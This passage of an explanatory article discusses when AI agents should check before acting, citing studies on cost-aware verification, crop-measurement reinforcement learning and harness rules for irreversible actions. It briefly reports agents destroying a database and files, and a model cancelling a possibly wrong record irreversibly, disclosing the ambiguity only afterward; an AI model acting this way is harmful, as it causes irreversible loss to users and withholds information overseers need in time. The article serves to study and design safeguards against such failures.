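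The condition also has to test the right property. "Delete this volume if it hasn't changed" would not have saved PocketOS's database, but "delete this volume if it belongs to staging" would have. Many outside services don't offer conditional operations. An agent can place a share order with a maximum price, but it can't send an email on the condition that the recipient still works at the company.

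### Do agents choose well?

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, weighs its uncertainty against the reward it loses by checking. In all three tasks, each check reduced the reward for a correct answer. Their method also gives the model an estimate of the relevant probabilities.

In a simple guessing game, one of three boxes contained a prize. The model could guess which one, or open boxes to check and lose part of the reward each time. When its prompt included the probabilities, it followed the researchers' reference strategy in 94 of 100 games. Without them it did so in 23, though it then had little basis for choosing the best action. With the probabilities supplied but its reasoning switched off, it followed the strategy in 20.

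The reference strategy may be imperfect. As summarized in the paper, it has the model keep opening boxes unless one box's probability of being the right one exceeds the share of the reward left after opening a box. With three equally likely boxes and a share of 40%, the model would open a box and expect a reward of 0.27, although guessing immediately would give an expected 0.33.

In the second task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look up a document first. If a lookup halves the reward and gives a 58% chance of a correct answer, its expected value is 29% of the full reward, so the model should answer from memory only if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. But the model's stated confidence was a poor estimate of that chance. Ding and colleagues used past answers to correct it, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. With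 the corrected confidence, the model's decision to look up a document depended much more on how much the lookup would reduce the reward, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

The third task was closest to a coding agent's work. The model had to read a data file without knowing details of its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code straight away, and the file's name was a partial clue to the format. Ding and colleagues varied the relative penalties for tests and code runs. They also trained versions of the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached with few checks.

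| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with estimated probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with estimated probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Without the estimates, both the prompted and the trained agent always ran a test before their first code run, however large the penalty for testing. Training reduced the number of tests but didn't teach the agent when to skip them. With the estimates, the agents sometimes ran their code first, and did so more often when the penalty for a code run was small. Reward rose only slightly, by 3.5% for the trained agent. The estimates came from a separate model trained on file names, so they gave the prompted agent information it otherwise lacked.

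These agents checked too much, while the agents that lost Gupta's files and PocketOS's database checked too little. The two findings are compatible. In the experiment, the prompt listed the checks and their costs, and an agent that made a mistake lost only the reward. The coding agents had to think of the right check themselves. In AMV-Guard's tests on ToolSandbox, an adapted version of Ding and colleagues' method rarely checked, and harmful actions went ahead in 63.6% of cases, almost as often as with no checks.

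Agents seem to give some weight to whether they can undo an action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), which tested agents on incomplete tool results, found that they acted more readily when the action was reversible. But in one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B often cancelled a record that might have been the wrong one, even though the cancellation was irreversible. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other matching record in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

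#### Learning when observations cost money

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to observe selectively if it is penalised for each observation during training. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) found this in a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, tested it on a more realistic problem, fertilising a simulated field of winter wheat in the Netherlands.

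Each week for 47 weeks, the researchers' agent decided how much nitrogen to apply and which of six quantities to measure. One of the six was a random number unrelated to the crop. The agent could always see the weather and the crop's stage of development. The researchers set prices in kilograms of wheat, trained the agent on odd-numbered years, and tested it on even-numbered ones.

| Price of a measurement | Leaf area | Soil moisture | Soil nitrogen | Random number | Median yield (tonnes per hectare) |
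|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 23.9 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
| Realistic (5–25 kg) | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| Very high (60 kg) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

The middle columns show the average number of measurements a year. When measurements were free, the agent took the useless one about as often as the others. At realistic prices, it almost never took the useless one and mostly chose the two cheapest, at 5 kg each. It usually began measuring near flowering, an important stage for grain formation.

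The agent may have been responding to cost more than usefulness. It measured the crop's biomass, which is informative but cost 25 kg, as rarely as it took the random number. When every measurement cost 10 kg, it took the random number once a year and each of the others 1.5 to 2.2 times, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

The financial benefit was also modest. At realistic prices, the median yield was 160 kg per hectare higher than with a fixed fertilising schedule, but the measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kg. Yields varied enough between years to make the difference uncertain. The agent had even more trouble learning to do without measurements. At the very high price, its median yield was below the 7.21 tonnes of an agent that had no crop measurements and only had to learn when to fertilise.

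### When the numbers are unknown

An agent can often apply the basic rule with rough estimates, which helps because it rarely knows the chance that its belief is false or the loss that would follow. In the folder example, the expected loss prevented is about 900 times the cost of checking, so the estimates could be far off without changing the decision.

For irreversible actions, a fixed rule is better than calculating whether a check is worthwhile. The loss may be hard to estimate, and an agent that wrongly believes it is working in a test environment will estimate both the risk and the loss as near zero. The harness can require a specific check before every such action, whatever the agent believes, and block the action if the check fails or can't run.

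This requires a list of irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions as changing nothing, reversible or irreversible, based on how the developer has configured the tools, so the harness knows the class before the agent starts. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far later actions could undo or compensate for a tool call, and gives effects outside the system a score of zero. A developer can't always rely on a tool's own label. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, the standard many agents use to connect to tools, lets a tool declare itself read-only or destructive, but warns against trusting such labels from an untrusted source. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how the agent reaches a service, as with deletions through Railway's dashboard and its API.

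The drop in completed tasks in AppWorld suggests that a fixed rule for every action would use too many resources. For frequent, reversible actions, an agent can estimate the risk of error from logs. If its "folder created" message was wrong 14 times in 2,000 past runs, the risk is about 0.7%. The same logs can show how often a state changes, which gives $\lambda$. AMV-Guard estimates the risk from features such as a memory's age, its source, and the model's own confidence. After these estimates were calibrated on past cases, the average gap between predicted and actual error rates was 0.082, compared with 0.319 for the model's raw confidence.

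Logs contain only the errors that someone noticed, so a harness should also check a random sample of apparently successful actions. Logs also provide little evidence about unusual conditions, such as the delays that made AWS's check outdated. Even if no error occurred in $n$ independent cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$, or 1% after 300 cases. Showing that the folder check isn't worthwhile would take about 135,000 cases without an error.

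Without a record from which to estimate the probability of failure, a developer can plan for the worst case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a schedule for an unknown probability of failure that minimizes the greatest possible expected cost. The developer still needs a figure for the loss a failure would cause, and logs of ordinary runs seldom include a disaster from which to estimate it. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong value set by hand silently changes which actions go ahead, and they recommend documenting and auditing the figure.
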